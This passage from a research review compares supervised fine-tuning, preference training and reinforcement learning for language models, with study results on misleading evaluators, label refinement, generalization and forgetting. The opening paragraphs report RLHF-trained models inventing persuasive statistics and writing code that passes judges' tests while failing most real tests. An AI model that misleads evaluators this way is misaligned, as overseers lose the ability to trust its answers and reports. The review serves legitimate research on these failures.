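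The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. The SFT model's inventions were often irrelevant, and its arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the model argued consistently and invented statistics that the judges found persuasive. Its programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the judges' own tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the SFT model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

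When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose much less. This suggests the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found a serious weakness. The code cut the stories off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model was given none of the story. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model had enough information to identify the right answer, so training could only reward answers that sounded right. They then repeated the version with the general chat reward, using a newer model, the whole story and a requirement to reason before answering, and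 accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In a reply published with a version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts off text, and that they withheld the story to imitate people who don't have time to read it.

The critique makes it hard to treat Wen's figures as typical of RLHF. A developer who gives the reward model the source text should get much better results. But Chandna and colleagues fixed only one of the three setups and used no human judges, so they haven't shown that the corrected model's remaining errors are easy to spot. The human results still apply when the reward model can't check the facts and the judge is in a hurry, as in Wen's study. Those conditions will become more common as models do more work that people struggle to check.

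### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Unreliable people give worse demonstrations as well as worse comparisons. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested how this affects both stages of training. In most of the experiments, a small model that often made mistakes wrote the demonstrations and judged the comparisons for a larger one. The models had 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely.

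After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than its small teacher model, though it copied some of the teacher's errors and did much worse than a model trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

Ye and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to improve the demonstrations instead:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train an SFT model on each.
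2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it wasn't trained on, so that it can't simply repeat the mistakes it memorized.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
5. Train a new SFT model from the base model on the revised dataset, and repeat.

Choosing between the old demonstration and a new answer can improve the data even with a mediocre judge. Suppose that only one of the two is right for each of 200 prompts, the old demonstration in 90 cases and the new answer in 110. A judge who picks the right one 70% of the time raises the number of correct demonstrations from 90 to 140. The judge is still necessary, because performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations without any comparisons.

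Iterative label refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings, by at most about 8 percentage points. The researchers then asked people to write 1,000 demonstrations in one or two minutes each and make each comparison in a minute or less. GPT-4o evaluated the final models, and refinement again did better over two rounds. One hurried writer explained "random forest" as a forest missing from maps, and a judge replaced this with the model's description of the machine learning method.

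The explanation is again overoptimization. When comparisons are unreliable, DPO needs a strong penalty for moving away from the SFT model, or it learns the judge's mistakes. But an SFT model trained on bad demonstrations has to change a lot to become good, and the penalty prevents this. Refinement avoids the conflict by restarting from the base model each time, so a wrong comparison adds one bad demonstration instead of pushing the model further in the wrong direction.

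DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were perfectly reliable, so the result doesn't favor refinement in every case. Ye and colleagues also didn't test PPO with a separate reward model, which might be less affected by unreliable judges.

### An error floor, and how to lower it

Neither method can correct a mistake that nobody supervising the model would notice. Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, turns this into a general argument that covers demonstrations, comparisons and rankings alike. If $Y^*$ is the right answer, $S$ is what people supply and $\Theta$ is the trained model, then

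$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. If all the model's information about the right answer comes through people, it can't contain more than they supplied. When people's judgments leave out something that matters, some error remains, even with unlimited data and a perfect training method.

In the earlier quiz, the error floor is the 30% of questions with a shared misconception. If the same people compared answers, the floor would be the same, because most of them would prefer "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. Looking up the capital would lower the floor.

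The paper's main theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because it assumes that the model people prefer is worse than the best possible one. A developer needs to find out whether this is true of a particular task. A related theorem about RLHF states that any bias that varies between models must reduce quality. This is too strong, because a preference for long answers does no harm if the longest answer is also the best.

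The experiments on real preference data are weak too. Rodriguez Dominguez trained small reward models on 1,000 human comparisons, with and without an extra score from another language model. The extra score raised the best accuracy from 44.1% to 46.5%, but guessing would get 50%. The useful part of the argument is that an extra signal can lower the floor only if it contains information about the right answer that people's judgments lack. Running a program often provides such information, but a second model that learned from the same people may not.

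Developers can also use models to help the judges. Wen and colleagues list several methods, in which a model breaks a task into parts, writes test cases, criticizes an answer or debates another model. These methods address the cause of the problem, but most studies haven't tested them on errors that training had made convincing. Outside checks can miss errors too. In Wen's programming experiment, the reward came from running the code on two tests, and the model learned to pass those while still failing others.

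## Unfamiliar prompts and tasks with checkable answers

Most recent comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning use verifiable rewards, and their SFT demonstrations often come from other models. These studies can show whether a model learns more from copying good answers or from having its own answers scored, but they are only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Most of the human evaluations left open how each method affects a model's answers to prompts unlike those in its training data. For preference training, the main evidence is Kirk and colleagues' study, in which models trained with RLHF kept more of their quality than SFT models on multi-step instructions but not on news articles.

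### Memorizing and generalizing

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues changed the rules of two tasks between training and testing. In the first, a card game, the model had to combine four cards arithmetically to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model had to find a route through a city. It learned to give its moves as compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

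The researchers used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters that accepts images. After some initial SFT to teach it the answer format, they continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation. These are the results under the changed rules, as the share of games won or of single moves that were correct:

| Task | Before further training | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
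| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Shin's (2026) journal-club review, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which has the same title as the study it reviews, summarizes the finding that SFT tends to memorize its training data, while reinforcement learning carries over to new rules in both text and images. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that SFT was still useful in the study because it established the answer format and the model's first attempts at the task.

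A score of 1.3% in navigation is well below what guessing should achieve, so the SFT model was probably still giving compass directions, which the new rules didn't accept. If so, it failed to follow the changed instruction but may still have been able to find the route. The model trained with reinforcement learning did less well in the card game, where it failed about 85% of the time.

Later studies found the same pattern on other tasks. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models to find the likeliest explanation for a set of facts. The SFT and reinforcement learning versions used the same tasks and answer format, but the SFT version learned by copying reasoning that a model had written. Reinforcement learning did better on every task held out of training with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on 9 of 11 with a 7-billion-parameter model.

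*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behavior on one task and tested them on others. On those other tasks, the model did worse than before training with all three recipes that included SFT, and better with all three that used only reinforcement learning. The paper's explanation is that SFT had taught the model a single form of answer, while the other tasks needed several.

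### A fairer test for SFT

Reinforcement learning usually trains on much more text than SFT, even when both use the same prompts. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explains reinforcement learning's advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, then tested it on other maths problems and on 12 kinds of task outside maths, including science questions and planning.

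Reinforcement learning raised the average score outside maths from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did about as well in maths but worse on the other tasks. However, reinforcement learning had used eight answers to each problem, so the researchers gave SFT more data:

| SFT data | Examples | Outside maths, compared with reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct answer per problem | about 15,000 | Worse |
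| As many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found | about 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| The same, plus the wrong answers | about 138,000 | About equal |
| As many answers, 90% from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger one | about 138,000 | Better |

Wrong answers may have helped because many of their steps are correct. Hou and colleagues also had a model label the methods in the solutions, and it found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and the trained model then used those methods more often outside maths.

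This is a good argument against the claim that SFT can only memorize. SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has found, but this recipe still needs reinforcement learning first, because the best demonstrations came mostly from a model already trained with it. Those demonstrations also worked better than the ones from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model.

Part of the original gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, about the same as guessing. The reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%, and the model that copied one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. That last score is far below chance, probably because the model gave answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. MMLU-Pro accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

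### Forgetting

Besides losing facts, a fine-tuned model can get worse at skills it had before. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) describes the main explanation, which comes from Shenfeld and colleagues (2025). Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on outputs the current model has just produced, so its updates tend to keep the model close to where it started. SFT trains on text from elsewhere, which can move the model far from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot more when their KL divergence from the base model was larger.

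A formula in Karan and colleagues' paper shows why two equally accurate models can be at very different distances. Let $p$ be the starting model, $Z$ the probability that it gives an acceptable answer to a prompt, and $p_C$ the same model with all its unacceptable answers removed. For any model $\pi$ that gives only acceptable answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_C) - \log Z.$$

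The closest such model is $p_C$, at a distance of $-\log Z$. If the starting model is right a quarter of the time, that distance is $\ln 4$, or 1.4. If a demonstrator always writes the same correct solution, and the starting model would write it once in a million attempts, a perfect copy of the demonstrator is also right every time, but its distance is $\ln 10^6$, or 13.8. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a small KL penalty, the target of reinforcement learning is close to $p_C$, while the target of SFT is the demonstrator.

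If distance from the starting model is the problem, a developer could keep SFT and change the demonstrations. Karan and colleagues have the starting model rewrite expert solutions in its own words. Their algorithm then repeatedly picks a random point in the rewritten solution and has the model write a new continuation, with the expert's solution still available to it. The algorithm is more likely to keep the new version if the starting model would give it a higher probability without access to the expert's solution.

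They compared SFT on the original and rewritten solutions with an on-policy method. For maths, this was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same prompt. For chemistry and medicine, it was self-distillation, in which the model learns to answer as it would if it could see the expert's solution. "Earlier skills" is an average over tests in other subjects:

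| Subject and measure | Before training | SFT, original solutions | On-policy method | SFT, rewritten solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| Earlier skills | 59.7% | 52.0% | 56.8% | 58.6% |
| Maths, four tests | 31.8% | 24.2% | 45.7% | 53.4% |
| Earlier skills | 42.2% | 38.9% | 41.4% | 42.0% |
| Medicine | 35.3% | 44.8% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Earlier skills | 59.7% | 35.3% | 50.1% | 51.6% |

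Ordinary SFT on medical questions could cause severe forgetting, with accuracy on school-level maths problems falling from 91.8% to 36.4%. With the rewritten solutions, accuracy fell only to 83.3%. Both runs used the same loss function, so much of the forgetting came from the text and not from supervised training. The rewriting also has to suit the model, since Qwen did very badly when trained on solutions rewritten for a different model.

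The evidence that this kind of SFT beats reinforcement learning in maths is weaker. Most of SFT's 8-point lead comes from one test, MATH500, on which the GRPO model scored only 31.3%. The same model scored 45.7% on harder problems from the same collection, so it may have lost marks on MATH500 for the format of its answers. On the other three tests, SFT on rewritten solutions averaged 51.8% and GRPO averaged 50.5%.

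*On the Generalization of SFT* changes the loss instead of the data. When SFT trains on a demonstration, it raises a token's score most strongly if the model gives that token a low probability. A token at 1% has its score raised about ten times as strongly as a token at 90%. The paper multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, so the score of the 90% token is instead raised about nine times as strongly as that of the 1% token. This one-line change beat ordinary SFT on several difficult benchmarks. It should work poorly for teaching a model something truly new, though, because new material consists largely of tokens to which the model gives a low probability.

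### Two opposite results

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a task on which SFT did nearly all the work. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to diagnose faults in AI training jobs from their settings and logs, and a program graded its answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The mean rewards were:

| Training | Familiar kinds of task | Unfamiliar tasks |
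| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| SFT only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved 78% of the possible improvement on unfamiliar tasks. Reinforcement learning after SFT added about a third of a point out of 100, which was just large enough to be statistically significant.

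The conditions favored SFT. The demonstrations were perfect because they came from the program that generated the tasks. Reinforcement learning ran for 60 steps of 16 prompts, which is less than one pass over the 1,200 training tasks, while SFT made two passes. The unfamiliar tasks were fairly close to the training tasks, with new wording and numbers but the same subject. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the rules themselves changed, so a method learned in training could give wrong answers.

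Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Soft-SVeRL* on following detailed instructions, a task that many assistants face. They started with Command R7B, a small model from Cohere. For SFT, they trained it to imitate answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For reinforcement learning, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B checked each answer against a list of requirements, such as "exactly three bullet points", and the reward was the share of requirements the answer met.

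| Test | Before training | SFT on the 120B model's answers | Reinforcement learning with the 20B judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.9% | 81.9% | 84.2% |
| Maths (MATH500) | 87.6% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 35.7% | 31.8% | 39.3% |

This study is relatively close to RLHF compared with the others, because the reward came from a model's judgment rather than an exact check. Training still needed a good judge, as IFEval accuracy didn't improve when the starting model judged the answers. The training data contained no maths, so the maths scores also show that SFT caused forgetting and reinforcement learning did not. The 2-point lead on IFEval is less informative about unfamiliar prompts, because the training prompts used the same 25 types of instruction as the test.

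### The same demonstrations as a target and as a reward

In both of these studies, the two methods learned from different information, but *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used the same demonstrations for both. In RLSR, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and each answer is rewarded for being close in meaning to the demonstration. A separate model measures this by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. An answer can earn a high reward without sharing the demonstration's wording.

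A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a win rate of 21.0% after SFT and 26.3% after reinforcement learning on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a model. SFT followed by reinforcement learning gave 30.7%. Across three models and two datasets, the new method beat SFT on 9 to 16 of 18 other benchmarks. These results support the earlier suggestion that SFT uses demonstrations inefficiently. The paper calls the demonstrations human-labeled, but both datasets contain many answers written by models.

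The SFT baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 10 to 30 times higher than the one for reinforcement learning, and this could have increased forgetting. Bugs in common training software have also weakened SFT in several studies. One bug silently dropped some of the training examples in each update. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which fixing such bugs made plain SFT followed by reinforcement learning better than newer methods that had seemed to beat it. Wang and colleagues used one of the affected packages, OpenRLHF, for SFT.

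A reward can also leave out something that a demonstration contains. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained models to answer chemistry questions with software tools. All three models tested passed more questions after SFT alone than after reinforcement learning alone, by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The demonstrations ended with a full written answer, but the reward depended only on which tools the model had called, so reinforcement learning did not encourage the model to report the result well.

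### When reinforcement learning has something to learn from

The starting model's success rate explains many of these differences. GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same prompt. If the reward is 0 or 1 and all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. When each answer succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

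$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

| Success rate on the problem | Groups that teach the model something |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning therefore teaches the model little on problems it almost never solves, where a demonstration can help most, or on problems it has nearly mastered. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) applies this idea by using SFT for skills the model lacks and reinforcement learning for those it has partly learned. To sort the problems, it samples 64 answers to each and counts a problem as hard if fewer than a quarter are right.

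*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) uses the same fact to explain reinforcement learning's advantage on unfamiliar tasks. It argues that, in models that handle both images and text, reinforcement learning automatically concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT gives every example full weight. If this is right, a developer could get some of the benefit by choosing SFT examples of medium difficulty.

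But the average starting score doesn't settle which method will win. Sagtani and Garg's model and the one in Karan and colleagues' maths experiment both started at about 31%, with opposite results:

| Study | Starting score | Source of demonstrations | Better method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sagtani and Garg, familiar tasks | 31% | The program that made the tasks | SFT, by 50 points |
| Karan and colleagues, hard maths problems | 31.5% | Solutions supplied with the problems | Reinforcement learning, by 21 points |
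| Dash and colleagues, instructions | 74% | A larger model from another company | Reinforcement learning, by 2 points |

One likely reason is that models can reach an average of 31% in different ways. A model that solves 31% of maths problems outright probably solves many others some of the time, so GRPO gets many groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With partial credit, a model can average 0.31 by getting the same easy part of every task right and the rest wrong, so its answers to each task earn nearly the same reward.

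The demonstrations also differed. The fault-diagnosis answers were short, structured and always right, so the model had little to copy except the solution. The maths solutions were written in a style the model wouldn't have used, and copying them made it worse even at maths.

After SFT, Sagtani and Garg's model got the same score on all three test attempts on 89 of the 163 unfamiliar tasks where it could still improve. It was making the same mistake every time, and the researchers hypothesize that more attempts therefore gave reinforcement learning few better answers to reward. They expect reinforcement learning to add more when a model's remaining mistakes are inconsistent.

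*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on the model's own correct answers, using artificial problems at five levels of difficulty. SFT improved faster at first, especially on the easier levels, but then plateaued. Reinforcement learning kept improving and overtook it, with the largest gap on the hardest problems. A short comparison could therefore favor SFT even where reinforcement learning would do better with more training, which is a reason for caution about Sagtani and Garg's results after 60 steps.

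### What each stage adds

Open recipes that publish results after every stage show how these effects combine. The Tülu 3 models, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, followed that year's usual order of SFT, DPO and verifiable rewards. For the version with 8 billion parameters, the developers reported these scores:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
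| Chat (AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of 12 tests | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.8 |

Preference training helped by far the most in chat, where a model judges which answer is better. It also helped a good deal in maths, but programming and safety scores fell. The last stage rewarded correct maths answers and correctly followed instructions, and it helped most in those areas. Its contribution looks small partly because DPO had already made some of the same improvements. The preference stage relied largely on a model's comparisons instead of people's, so even this table doesn't measure RLHF directly.

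Reinforcement learning after SFT can also yield only small gains in programming. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that it raised a model's scores on three contest benchmarks by 1.8, 3.7 and 0.9 points, less than SFT had. Reinforcement learning without SFT also improved the model, but couldn't substitute for SFT.

Tests that resemble the training data can hide some of the benefit of reinforcement learning. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), a model learned to operate a computer by copying a stronger one. After SFT, it solved 37.3% of familiar tasks, almost the same as its teacher's 37.9%, and reinforcement learning brought no further gain. On unfamiliar benchmarks, however, the SFT model solved a net 93 more tasks than the base model, and reinforcement learning raised that to 129. Sagtani and Garg's much smaller gain was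 also clear only on unfamiliar tasks.

A better SFT model doesn't always lead to a better final model. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that high scores after SFT can come from simple or repetitive data, and that reinforcement learning sometimes gave much worse results when it started from the higher-scoring model. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), models trained on narrow and on varied demonstrations scored about the same after SFT, but the model trained on varied demonstrations scored much higher after reinforcement learning. The base model, a fairly weak one with 8 billion parameters, did worst when SFT was skipped. By contrast, in the study of models predicting their own behavior, reinforcement learning worked better without SFT first, because it could repair only part of the damage SFT had done.
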